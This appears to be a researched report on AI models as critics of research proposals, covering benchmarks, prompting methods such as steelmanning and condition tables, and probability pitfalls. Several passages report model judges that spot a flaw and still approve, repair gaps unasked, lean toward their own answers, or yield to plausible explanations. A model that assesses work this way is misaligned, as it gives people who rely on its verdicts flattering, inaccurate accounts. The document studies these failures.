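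Moussa and colleagues' definition of soundness is also a problem. They ask whether similar uses of a method have succeeded or failed in the literature, which is closer to prior plausibility than to what reviewers mean by soundness. In the invented study of reversed sentences, a search might find earlier successes or failures with reordered text, but neither would reveal that one model gets twice as much of it. Moussa and colleagues acknowledge that the system may misjudge a method that the literature has not yet proven, but they argue that most ideas have some precedent.

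Ho and colleagues tested ScholarEval as a filter by having it score every method in a proposal from 0 to 10 and averaging the scores. Some methods got no score because the search found no relevant literature, so the main comparison uses 350 proposals in which every method got a score. This leaves out the proposals with the least precedent, on which a literature search would probably work least well.

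| Critic, on the same 350 proposals | Unsound accepted | Sound rejected | Macro F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 93.2% | 2.0% | 47.5 | 0.56 |
| Strict prompt | 9.7% | 73.7% | 44.8 | 0.66 |
| ScholarEval, pass mark 7 | 97.1% | 0.8% | 44.2 | 0.51 |
| ScholarEval, pass mark 8 | 66.0% | 26.7% | 53.6 | 0.21 |

With a pass mark of 5 or 6, ScholarEval accepted every proposal. At 8 it had the best macro F1, and Ho and colleagues call it a modestly better classifier, but its d′ was the lowest of all. It rejected 34% of the unsound proposals. A curve drawn through the two prompts' results suggests that a plain prompt with the same rate of false dismissals would reject about half. Only 103 of the 350 proposals were unsound, so the gap could be partly due to chance. The search produced a threshold between two extremes, but nothing in these figures suggests that it improved discrimination.

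### Reviewers who had seen the results

The most serious objection to SoundnessBench is that its labels come from reviewers who had read whole papers, while the models saw only proposals. A reviewer may have scored soundness high partly because the results were convincing, or low because the analysis was careless, and neither is visible in the proposal. The studies of human reviewers described earlier also suggest that welcome results can raise a reader's opinion of a method.

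Ho and colleagues therefore had experts judge 327 of the proposals from the proposal alone, without the results. The published percentages imply that the experts agreed with the reviewers on 260 of them. Most of the disagreements were over proposals that the reviewers had scored as sound. The experts agreed on 191 of the 208 proposals scored as unsound, but on only 69 of the 119 scored as sound, and called the other 42% unsound.

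The finding that models accept too many unsound proposals holds up fairly well against the objection, because people who saw only the plan could usually tell that something was wrong. It is less certain that the false dismissals are errors, because a strict critic that rejects a proposal from a well-reviewed paper may be right about the plan.

Even with cleaner labels, the models rejected most sound proposals under the strict prompt. On the 260 proposals where experts and reviewers agreed, the models on average accepted 63.3% of unsound proposals and recognised 92.0% of sound ones under the standard prompt, compared with 14.4% and 33.0% under the strict prompt. Under the strict prompt, they also dismissed 61.3% of the sound proposals whose papers ICLR had selected for special presentation, compared with 63.8% of all sound proposals. This second check is weaker because the conference had seen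 the papers' results when it selected them.

The models look more capable when scored against the experts than against the reviewers. Under the standard prompt, their mean rates on all 327 proposals give a d′ of 0.58 when their verdicts are scored against the reviewers, and 0.97 when the same verdicts are scored against the experts. A good part of the models' apparent weakness comes from comparing them with reviewers who had information the models didn't.

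On the full benchmark, mean macro F1 falls from 54.9 to 49.3 when the prompt becomes strict, but on the 327 proposals with expert labels it rises from 48.9 to 56.5. Measured by d′, the models discriminate less well under the strict prompt in both cases. Macro F1 rises on the expert-labelled set mainly because more of its proposals are unsound, 74% by the experts' count compared with 42% in the full benchmark. A critic that rejects proposals readily gets a higher macro F1 when more of them are unsound.

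### Memory, model size and obvious flaws

ICLR papers and reviews are public, so a model may have been trained on some of them. But memorizing the verdicts should have led it to catch more unsound proposals, and the rate of false acceptance is high. Ho and colleagues also looked separately at 2026 submissions, using models whose training data ended before the submission period. These models accepted 77.5% of unsound proposals from 2026 and 73.9% of those from all years. Masking method names and other identifying phrases changed the rates by about one percentage point.

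Larger models were more lenient. Among six Qwen3.5 models given the standard prompt, the smallest, with 2 billion parameters, accepted 69.0% of unsound proposals, and the 35-billion model accepted 80.8%. Ho and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that scale does not remove the optimism, but the share of sound proposals accepted rose faster, from 71.8% to 92.8%. The small model could hardly tell the two kinds of proposal apart (d′ = 0.08). The larger one had some ability to do so (d′ = 0.59), though its lenient threshold concealed this. Training the 35-billion model to follow instructions made almost no difference to its leniency, as the version without that training accepted 81.0% of unsound proposals.

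A rule based only on proposal length rejected 58.5% of unsound proposals and 36.7% of sound ones, for a d′ of 0.55. The rule had some help from the labels, because the researchers set its cut-off midway between the average lengths of the two groups. Even so, its d′ is close to the 0.75 calculated from the models' mean rates under the standard prompt, and higher than those of LLaMA-3.3-70B and Kimi-Linear.

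Models can recognise a gross flaw. In 100 sound proposals, the researchers replaced the datasets and metrics with ones from an unrelated field, so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 had approved 77% of the originals but approved only 1% of the altered versions. That gives a d′ of about 3.1, three times its value on naturally unsound proposals. The test covered only GPT-5.4, which was the least inclined of the 12 models to accept unsound proposals under the standard prompt.

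With subtler flaws, models sometimes identify the problem and still approve the proposal. One unsound proposal describes a system that learns from both sound and video but needs only one of them in use. Its hypothesis is that the system will perform well with less computation, yet none of the listed metrics measures computation. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission, called it important, and then chose "high" because the plan had sensible baselines and covered several tasks. Opus 4.6 suggested that the missing measurements might be "implicitly covered". In another case, ICLR's reviewers objected that a small language model had been trained on data from the tasks used to test it, while its much larger rivals had not. GPT-5.4 questioned whether the comparison was fair but still judged the proposal closer to "high" than to "low".

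Ho and colleagues suggest that familiar benchmarks and baselines may outweigh a gap in the test of the central claim. The standard prompt's wording may contribute, because it offers only two options and reserves "low" for weak or fundamentally flawed work. In such cases the critic has found the flaw but misjudges what it means for the conclusion.

### Later models

The leaderboard on the project page lists the same 12 models and none of their successors. The nearest evidence on newer models comes from a related test. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment plans from highly rated machine-learning papers and had a language model insert one methodological flaw into a copy of each. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. A critic reads both versions and says which is sounder, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. It scores a point only if it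 is right both times, so guessing would earn 25%.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43% on the 1,858 pairs, and the later Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to judge 7.8% of the pairs, and scored about 79% when Opus 5's answers were used for those. Anthropic makes all three models, and three of the paper's four authors are at Anthropic or in its fellows programme. The researchers had removed pairs that were easy for a group of models, so the scores are lower than they would be on an unfiltered set. Based on a human check, an estimated 86% of the pairs were valid.

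A critic that must choose between two plans can't approve both or reject both, so its threshold for rejection doesn't affect the result. The gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 is therefore better evidence of an improved ability to tell sound plans from flawed ones than a lower acceptance rate would be. The order of the plans can still bias the choice. Counting each order separately, Opus 4.6 picked the original 66% of the time. When it was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice usually named the planted flaw.

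Ebadian and colleagues found that models that chose the flawed plan often praised it for being specific, open about its procedure or conventional. One model preferred a plan that leaked information about the right answers because the plan disclosed the leak. Another treated agreement with common practice as a sign of sound method. The models saw a better plan beside the flawed one, so the test doesn't show how many unsound proposals Opus 5 would approve when screening them one at a time.

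## Asking the critic to state the strongest version first

Stricter wording mostly changed how readily the models rejected proposals. Another approach, steelman-first prompting, requires the critic to restate an idea in the strongest form its text supports before criticising it. The name comes from the opposite of a straw man, which is a weakened version of somebody's position that is easy to attack.

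### The procedure and its roots

The critic first restates the claim, the reasoning and the planned tests as clearly and fairly as it can, ignoring typos and clumsy phrasing. It then checks whether the author would accept the restatement as their own idea, and corrects it if not. It looks for flaws only after this check, using the restated version.

This procedure comes from the principle of charity, the philosophical rule that readers should interpret a speaker's words in the most reasonable way those words allow. Rapoport's rules turn the principle into steps. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set them out in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013) and credited them to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. A critic should first restate the other person's position so well that they wish they had put it that way. The critic should then list the points of agreement, mention anything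 learned from the other person, and only then object.

Stating the strongest version of an idea first should reduce false dismissals that come from misreading. For example, a proposal might be to train a language model on text with its sentences in reverse order. A hasty critic might think the words are reversed too, and reject the plan because the model would learn to write backwards. To restate the plan, the critic has to reread the proposal, which keeps each sentence intact and changes only the order. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for restating a plan first, so that the critic evaluates the plan rather than its typos and weak phrasing. The benefit should be smaller when a critic has read the idea correctly and finds it unlikely, because the strongest version may still be unlikely.

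A critic that screens hundreds of proposals usually can't check its restatements with the authors, but a second request to a model can partly replace that check. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) describes this approach for arguments taken from debates. With one prompt, a model rewrites an argument as a list of premises and a conclusion. With another, a model explains step by step whether the rewritten argument is faithful to the original, then answers yes or no.

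### The iron man

A restatement can also be too strong. Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, call this an iron man and argue that it can be as much of a fallacy as a straw man. Their earlier conference version, *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), describes the general form, in which one person offers an argument that can't be defended and another replaces it with a better one, often for the benefit of an audience.

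In one of their cases, the American politician Eric Cantor denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer pointed out that Reagan had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall by the end of Reagan's presidency, a more defensible claim than the one Cantor had made. The substitution made the interviewer look ill-informed, although her criticism was accurate.

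Aikin and Casey do not object to all such improvements. They give several reasons in favour of them: people are more likely to reach the truth by facing the best opposing argument, charity helps underrepresented groups get a hearing, and a teacher who improves a student's half-formed point shows the student how to argue. But *Don’t Feed The Trolls* lists four circumstances in which an iron man is a mistake:

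- The argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful even after reconstruction.
- Improving and answering it would take time that more important issues need.
- Taking it seriously would encourage more badly formed arguments.
- The improved version makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

Loweimi and colleagues identify another danger, that an AI critic may fix the gaps in a weak plan and then approve the fixed version. In their example, a company's three-year, $5 million expansion plan has no hiring schedule. A model asked to steelman the plan might invent one, then conclude that the staffing risk is under control.

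This can happen with the reversed-sentence proposal, which gives its two models unequal amounts of training text. An AI critic might restate the plan as, "The researcher will train two models that differ only in the order of their sentences, then compare them on a planning benchmark." The restatement reads well and seems fair, but "differ only" wrongly implies that both models get the same amount of text. A critic that reads this version will see a controlled comparison and approve it. The same thing can happen if the restatement describes the two models correctly but leaves out how much text each one gets.

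The author's approval is a weak safeguard here, because few authors would object to a restatement that removes a flaw from their plan. Rapoport's first rule even encourages the critic to improve on the original, by aiming for a version the author wishes they had written. Models also fill gaps without being asked to be charitable, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it excused the missing measurements in a SoundnessBench proposal.

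Whether steelmanning helps depends on how many misreadings it corrects and how many flaws it hides. Suppose the strict critic from the earlier example, which rejects 84 of 100 unsound ideas and 50 of 100 sound ones, now approves 20 of the sound ideas it had rejected because it misread them. If steelmanning also hides the flaws in 10 of the unsound ideas it used to reject, the critic rejects 74 unsound ideas, and its d′ rises from 0.99 to 1.17. If steelmanning hides the flaws in 30, the critic rejects only 54, and d′ falls to 0.62. At about 16, d′ doesn't change. The critic approves more ideas in all these cases, so you can't tell from its approval rate whether it has improved.

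### Listing the repairs separately

Loweimi and colleagues recommend asking for the strongest version that the plan's own text supports, with any repair listed separately. Their own sample prompt is less careful. It tells the model to steelman the plan and to use only the figures in it, but places no limit on other repairs. A prompt that follows their advice for research proposals could read:

> Review the research proposal below. Complete each step in writing before starting the next.
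>
> 1. Restate the claim, the reasoning and the planned tests in the strongest form that the proposal's own text supports. Ignore spelling and style. After each sentence, quote the words that support it. Keep every detail that could affect the result, including those that weaken the plan.
> 2. List every repair, meaning anything that would strengthen the plan but is not in its text. Mark each one "text is silent" or "text says otherwise". If there are no repairs, write "none".
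> 3. Compare the restatement with the proposal. If the restatement contains any repairs, move them to the list. If it is missing any detail that could affect the result, add that detail.
> 4. Criticise the restatement without the repairs. For each flaw, explain how it affects the conclusion.
> 5. Give one verdict on the proposal as written and another on the proposal with the listed repairs.

When restating the reversed-sentence plan, the critic would have to mention that one model gets twice as much text. It would then list "give both models the same amount of text" as a repair and mark it "text says otherwise". The plan would fail as written but could pass with the repair. A funder deciding whether to pay for this exact plan needs the verdict on the plan as written, while a supervisor helping the author improve it may care more about the verdict with the repair.

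The label "text is silent" covers details the proposal doesn't give, such as whether the two models are the same size. A critic could reasonably assume they are, since researchers usually compare models of equal size, but the list shows that this is an assumption.

The repair list should also include any premises the critic adds. The reconstruction prompt in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* lets the model supply implicit premises. This is often necessary, because few arguments state everything they rely on, but any argument can be made valid if the model may add any premise. The reversed-sentence argument, for example, would hold if doubling the training text had no effect on planning scores. A critic that adds this premise without listing it hides the flaw. Listing every condition an idea depends on is a separate method, which can build on the repair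 list.

Loweimi and colleagues argue for these steps but do not test them, and describe their paper as a tutorial rather than a benchmarking study. A brief search found no controlled trial of steelman-first critique on research proposals, so we can't assume that the method improves an AI critic. A useful trial would give the same model a set of proposals that experts had labelled sound or unsound. It would compare plain criticism with criticism after a steelman, both with and without the repair list, and count how often the model rejected sound proposals and accepted unsound ones.

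### When a plausible case sways the judge

Even a faithful steelman could mislead a critic, because the critic reads a fluent case for the idea just before judging it. The closest evidence comes from *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models that accept images as well as text. The researchers gave each model an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The models had no answer key, so they had to check the image.

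The main test used 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. The researchers kept each answer fixed and changed only the text that came with it. The judges saw either no explanation, a plain justification written afterwards, the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini gave with its answer, or that reasoning rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques. One control used generic text that could accompany any answer, and another used reasoning about a different question.

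| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | +0.39 | +0.04 |
| Original reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | +0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive rewriting | 29.9% | 12.6% | +0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| Reasoning about another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | −0.95 | +0.05 |

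The paper defines c with the opposite sign, so the table reverses its signs to match the earlier tables. All three kinds of relevant explanation made the judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Average discrimination barely changed, although the estimates are uncertain enough to allow a modest change in either direction. For plain justifications, the 95% interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

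The explanations also led judges to accept 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without them. Generic text did this for only 10%, so the judges were responding to what the explanations said about the answer, not just to the extra text. Persuasive language made no difference on average, which means that asking a model to write its steelman in a neutral tone is unlikely to prevent the problem.

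Explanations affected the judges very differently. The eight open models rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when they saw a relevant explanation. With a plain justification, GPT-5.4's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 35.4% to 27.1%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 61.5% to 67.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%.

Six of the open models rated wrong answers about 14 points higher out of 100 when the answers came with a separate explanation. The increase was 20 to 23 points when the researchers merged the answer and explanation into a single response. A steelman also presents a claim and its support as one piece of text, so the merged format may be the closer comparison.

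Cai and colleagues tested one-sentence instructions added to the prompts of ten judges reading persuasive explanations. Without an added instruction, the judges rejected 24.4% of wrong answers and 11.3% of correct ones. Telling them to be conservative in accepting answers raised these rates to 30.4% and 14.3%, and telling them to work out an answer first raised them to 27.5% and 13.3%. Warning them that the explanation might be biasing or persuasive had almost no effect. The judges' ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones changed little (d′, calculated from the mean rates, stayed close to 0.5 throughout), so the first two instructions mainly made them stricter.

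Another instruction, to summarise the explanation before judging, resembles the first step of steelmanning. On average it changed nothing, with rates of 24.2% and 11.8%. Gemini 3 Flash rejected more wrong answers with it (41.7%, up from 30.8%), while Gemma 3-12B rejected fewer (15.8%, down from 25.8%). But the prompt also limited the judges' output to their final answer, so they couldn't write a summary. The result therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a critic writes out its restatement.

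### When the judge wrote the case itself

In most of these tests, one model wrote the explanation and another judged it. In steelman-first prompting, the same model usually does both. The model may be less swayed by its own steelman, because it wrote the case on instruction and must attack it next. But it may also be more swayed, because a language model continues from the text it has already produced, and a strong case for an idea could carry over into the verdict. Cai and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

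Two models also judged their own answers, in a new prompt that did not say who had written them. When the answers came without explanations, GPT-5.4 mini rejected 17.7% of its own wrong answers and 28.0% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 31.2% of its own and 40.6% of GPT-5.4 mini's. Each model also rejected fewer of its own correct answers than of the other's. The eight judges that saw both sets rejected about the same share of wrong answers in each, on average, so one set wasn't simply easier to catch. But the samples were small, and chance could explain the gaps.

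When the prompt also included the model's own reasoning, the share of its own wrong answers that it rejected fell further, to 13.5% for GPT-5.4 mini and 20.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. So a model's own supporting argument can still make it more lenient, at least when the argument appears in a new prompt with no instruction to attack it.

Research proposals also differ from these questions because a proposal already contains its author's case, while an answer about an image can stand alone. A steelman adds a second case, so it could have less effect than adding an explanation where there was none. On the other hand, a critic of a proposal has no image to check the case against.

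In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had each model defend an assigned side in a debate, and then repeated the questions. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions, DeepSeek V3.1 changed 44.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. But each model had also read its opponent's arguments, so we can't tell from these figures how much its own arguments contributed. When another model tried to persuade them instead, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its positions, DeepSeek V3.1 changed 37.8%, and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 27.2%.

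To limit a steelman's influence, a critic can read the original proposal and list its objections before seeing the steelman. A separate request can then use the steelman to remove any objections that rest on a misreading. The steelman can still affect which objections survive, but it can't stop the critic from noticing a flaw. This arrangement would also need testing.

### Asking "could you be wrong?"

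A simple safeguard is to challenge the critic after it answers. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) proposes following a model's response with that question. The idea comes from research on human judgment, in which psychologists ask people to consider the opposite of what they believe, or to imagine that a decision has failed and explain why. In one experiment Hills cites, people answered factual questions, thought about how they might be wrong, and then answered again. Hills puts the benefit of combining their two answers at roughly ten times that of simply asking for a second one.

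Hills demonstrates the prompt with three questions to ChatGPT-4o:

- In a word-matching task, the model assigned words about home and family to Sara and words about work to John. After the prompt, it said that it had followed gender stereotypes.
- In a medical question about a disorder of an organ that doesn't exist, the model first chose one of the proposed answers. After the prompt, it pointed out that the disorder seemed to be fictional.
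- When asked to describe the "too much choice" effect, in which more options supposedly make people less likely to choose or less satisfied, the model first left out the failed replications and critical reviews. After the prompt, it mentioned them.

Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and reports comparable results from three other models. The third case is the most relevant to research critique, because the model first presented a plausible claim without any evidence against it, then later raised such evidence.

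All three demonstrations, though, began with an answer that deserved to be questioned. Hills did not test the prompt on answers that were already right and complete, or compare it with a neutral one such as "tell me more". So the demonstrations can't show whether the prompt helps a model find real errors or just makes it express doubt about everything. The replies he prints all begin by conceding that the model could be wrong, which is true of almost any answer. He also suggests repeating the prompt until the model runs out of criticisms. An AI critic prompted this way could produce a long list of weak objections to a sound research proposal.

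If the question follows only approvals, it will probably push the critic towards rejection. That might offset some of the leniency that a supporting case creates, but only by raising the threshold for approval. It would be fairer to question the critic after every verdict. After an approval, the critic would be asked which flaw it may have missed or repaired without listing. After a rejection, it would be asked which objection may rest on a misreading, and it would have to check its reply against the proposal before changing its verdict.

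## Asking what would have to be true

Before judging whether an idea is right, a critic can work out what would have to be true for it to be right. This question comes from business strategy. Martin (2010), in *My Eureka Moment With Strategy*, describes a meeting where about ten mining company executives, half from the mine and half from head office, were arguing over five options. Each had a different view of the facts. Martin asked them to stop saying what was true and instead say what would have to be true for each option to be a fantastic choice. By the end of the day they had agreed on the conditions for all five options and had a plan for analysing the conditions that mattered most and that they doubted most.

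In *What Would Have to be True?*, Martin divides an analysis into logic (if these conditions hold, the option is good) and data about whether they hold. He thinks the question works because, in his experience, managers who disagree about the data can almost always agree on the logic. He therefore has them settle the conditions first, then agree on which data to collect. An option can then fail only by missing a condition that everyone had accepted.

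The question later became part of a fuller method, which Martin published in 2012 with A.G. Lafley, a former chief executive of Procter & Gamble, and two business professors. According to Rotman School of Management's *Bringing Science to the Art of Strategy*, a team lists the conditions for each option, judges how likely they are, and tests the ones that stand in the way. Inside Higher Ed describes the article as a preview of Lafley and Martin's book *Playing to Win*. For a single option, the procedure is:

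1. List the conditions under which the option would be the right choice.
2. Strike out any that are merely nice to have. If you would still choose the option without a condition, it doesn't belong on the list.
3. Mark the conditions that people doubt most.
4. Test those first.

Martin's evidence is his own cases, with no comparison group. Part of the benefit he describes is social, because the question gave managers a way to back down from positions they had been defending. An AI critic reviewing a stranger's proposal needs that less, but it could use the separation of logic from data, which is close to the separation of soundness from plausibility.

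### The weakest condition

Ehrig and Schmidt (2022), in *Theory-based Learning and Experimentation*, formalize a similar idea. They call the hoped-for outcome a conjecture and the conditions its premises. In the strategist's view, the premises must together be sufficient, so that the conjecture follows if they all hold, and each must be necessary, so that it no longer follows if any one is dropped. A single false premise therefore undoes the case for the conjecture, but confirming one premise proves very little.

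The running example is a simplified version of Tesla's strategy in 2008. The conjecture is that Tesla will become one of the five largest sellers of midsize cars, and one premise is that customers will rate its expensive early electric model at least as highly as petrol cars from established brands. Nobody could test the conjecture without building factories. But the premise about customers depends on smaller premises. One is that somebody can build a light enough battery with a range of 450 km, and a prototype would test that for a fraction of the cost.

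Ehrig and Schmidt rank premises by how unwilling the strategist is to question them. A conjecture can be no stronger than its weakest premise, so the strategist tests the weakest one first. If that premise can't be tested cheaply, the strategist breaks it into smaller premises until one of them can be.

### A table of conditions

A prompt that applies this to research proposals could read:

> Review the research proposal below.
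>
> 1. State the conclusion the planned tests are meant to support.
> 2. List the conditions that would have to be true for the hoped-for result to support that conclusion. Do not list the claim under test.
> 3. Remove any condition the conclusion doesn't need. Merge conditions that would hold or fail together.
> 4. Put the rest in a table with four columns: condition, why the idea needs it, confidence, and cheapest test. Rate your confidence in each condition as if all the conditions above it held. For each test, say what result would show that the condition is false.
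> 5. Assume that every condition holds. Describe any way the result could still come out as hoped while the conclusion is false.
> 6. Report separately the gaps found in step 5, the conditions the plan contradicts, and the condition you doubt most. Do not multiply the confidence ratings.

For the reversed-sentence proposal, the conclusion would be that reversing the sentences made the model plan further ahead, and the hoped-for result is a higher score for the reversed-order model. A critic might produce this table:

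| Condition | Why the idea needs it | Confidence | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extra training text gives neither model an advantage. | More text could explain the higher score. | Low: the reversed-order model gets twice as much. | Train two small models on ordinary text, one with twice as much. A clear gap refutes the condition. |
| 2. The models have the same size and settings. | A larger model could win because of its size. | High: the plan doesn't say, but researchers usually match them. | Ask the author. A mismatch refutes it. |
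| 3. The gap in scores is larger than chance differences between training runs. | Two runs of the same model can score differently. | Medium: the plan trains only one model of each kind. | Train several small models that differ only in their random starting values. Gaps as large as the expected gain refute it. |
| 4. The benchmark measures planning. | Better reading or recall could also raise the score. | Medium | Look at existing models' scores. If they don't fall as problems need more steps, the condition is doubtful. |
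| 5. The training text does not contain the benchmark's answers. | Memorised answers would look like planning. | High | Search the text. A match refutes it. |

Step 5 of the prompt then reveals a problem that is not in the table. Even if all five conditions hold, the reversed-order model could get the higher total score by doing better on problems that need only two steps, which wouldn't show that it plans *further* ahead. Reporting scores separately for short and long problems would fix this.

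The critic can now make three kinds of objection, and the author can answer each differently. First, the argument fails even if all the conditions hold, because a total score can't show how far ahead a model plans. Second, the plan contradicts condition 1, which the author can correct by giving both models the same amount of text. Third, the critic doubts condition 3, a factual question that a few small training runs could settle. In some fields, software can check the logic while people approve the assumptions, but here the critic has to do both.

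The remark "this is unlikely to work" doesn't belong in the table. The critic must either restate it as a doubt about a particular condition or report it separately as an opinion about the claim. This keeps a low opinion of the hypothesis from counting against the test, which is also why Step 2 excludes the claim itself.

Whether a flaw counts as a gap in the argument or a false condition depends partly on which conditions the critic lists. If the critic had left condition 1 out of the table, the unequal text would have come up in step 5 as a gap. Either way the author learns about the flaw, provided the critic thinks of it at some point.

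### How a long list can sink any idea

The author now fixes the amount of text and agrees to report long problems separately. That adds a sixth condition, that the benchmark contains enough long problems to show a difference. A critic gives each of the six conditions an 80% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or 26%. The critic may then reject the plan, even though it rated each condition as likely to hold.

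The result depends heavily on how many conditions are listed. If each condition is 80% likely, three give 51%, four give 41% and ten give 11%. A critic that rejected every plan below 50% would pass plans with three such conditions and fail those with four, whether or not they were sound. It would also penalise authors who spell out what their plans rely on.

Splitting a condition into two parts shouldn't change its overall probability. If a condition has an 80% chance of holding, the chances of its two parts must multiply to 80%, which they do if each is about 89%. But a critic that always uses "80%" for "probably" will give each part 80%, which multiplies to 64%.

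The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger whom Yudkowsky accused of it, quotes his description as jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. It covers three errors:

- People multiply the chance of each stage taken alone, when they should use its chance given that all the earlier stages have succeeded.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so they treat optional stages as necessary.
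- They avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to make the list longer.

Yudkowsky's main example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged Trump's chances at the later stages without imagining how much he would have learned from seeing Trump get through the earlier ones.

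Dependence between conditions can greatly change the chance that they all hold. In the reversed-sentence study, whether the models match, the answers stay out of the training text and the benchmark suits the question may all depend on how careful the research team is. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the team is careful, and that each of the six conditions has a 95% chance of holding if it is and a 35% chance if it isn't. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all six hold is 55%, about twice what multiplying the six overall chances gives. If the first five conditions hold, the team is almost certainly careful, so the chance of the sixth is about 95%.

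Kaufman had used the method to estimate the odds that people frozen after death (cryonics) would be revived. He replies that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in his original post explained, and that he knew of no other route worth counting. He accepts that it is hard to adjust far enough for stages that are only imagined. His first version also had so many categories labelled "other" that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. But he defends the general approach, because it makes people think through the steps and because businesses use it successfully to predict how many website visitors will buy something. A business can measure what share of the people who reach each step go on to the next, so its figures are already conditional, whereas a critic judging a new idea usually has no such records.

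Other routes to success raise the odds too. If an idea could succeed in two independent ways, each with a 26% chance, it would have a 45% chance overall. Ehrig and Schmidt give the example of Tesla starting with cheap cars and moving up to midsize ones, which would remove the need for a successful luxury model. In the reversed-sentence study, the author could use two different planning benchmarks, and the conclusion might still hold if one of them measured something else.

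An optimist can misuse this argument, just as a sceptic can misuse a long list of conditions. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that listing many routes and adding up slightly generous probabilities can make any outcome look likely. If four independent routes each have a 26% chance of working, adding the probabilities gives an impossible 104%, but the chance that at least one works is 70%.

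Ehrig and Schmidt treat a conjecture as only as strong as its weakest premise, instead of multiplying the probabilities of its premises. This rating works well for choosing what to test next, but it isn't a probability. A plan with 12 conditions at 80% gets the same rating as a plan with one, although it usually has more ways to fail. Still, a critic without good conditional estimates shouldn't reject a plan on the basis of multiplied probabilities.

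### The missing condition

The opposite failure is leaving out the condition that matters. If a critic of the original reversed-sentence plan lists only conditions 2 to 5, it will produce a table of reasonable assumptions and may well approve the plan, although one model gets twice as much text. The table could make this false acceptance more convincing, because it looks like a thorough check.

The first list of premises in Ehrig and Schmidt's Tesla example has the same kind of omission, since it leaves out charging stations. Their remedy is to collect objections, along with the reasons for each. An objection helps even when the strategist rejects it, because rejecting it often means accepting something new. For instance, someone objects that a battery with a 450 km range would make the car too heavy to accelerate faster than its petrol rivals. A strategist who accepts that large batteries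 are heavy but still believes in the plan must also believe that the car will be fast enough despite the weight. This hidden premise belongs on the list, and may need testing as early as the battery does.

In the reversed-sentence plan, an objection about the extra text would reveal condition 1 in the same way. A critic can raise such objections itself in step 5 of the prompt, but only if it looks for ways it could be wrong about the idea.

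### Do models look for tests that could prove them wrong?

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in April with a version of a classic psychology experiment. In 1960, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increased. Somebody who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a "yes" but learns little. Trying 1, 2, 3 also gets a "yes", which shows that the guess is wrong. The six people whose first announced rule was correct had tried about 1.8 sets that contradicted their current guess for every set that fitted it, compared with about 0.2 for the others.

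Jhaveri and colleagues used hidden rules such as "all odd" or "contains a prime number". They tested 11 set-ups, six in which the model reasons at length before it answers and five in which it doesn't. Three sizes of the Qwen3 model appear in both groups. Each set-up played 80 games of 45 rounds. In every round, the model stated a guess and then tested a set of three numbers. It won the game if any guess matched the rule.

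With an ordinary prompt, all 11 set-ups mostly tested numbers that fitted their guesses. GPT-4o won 11% of its games, and in every win its first guess was correct before it had tested anything.

The researchers then tried two prompts based on studies of people. "Think-in-Opposites" told the model to pick a feature of the example, test numbers with the opposite feature, and try sets that contradicted its idea as well as sets that confirmed it. "Dual-Goal" asked the model to find two rules, one for sets called DAX and one for all other sets, called MED. Each test returned "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". The averages below are calculated from the results for each set-up.

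| Prompt | With reasoning: games won | With reasoning: contradicting tests per fitting test | Without reasoning: games won | Without reasoning: contradicting tests per fitting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

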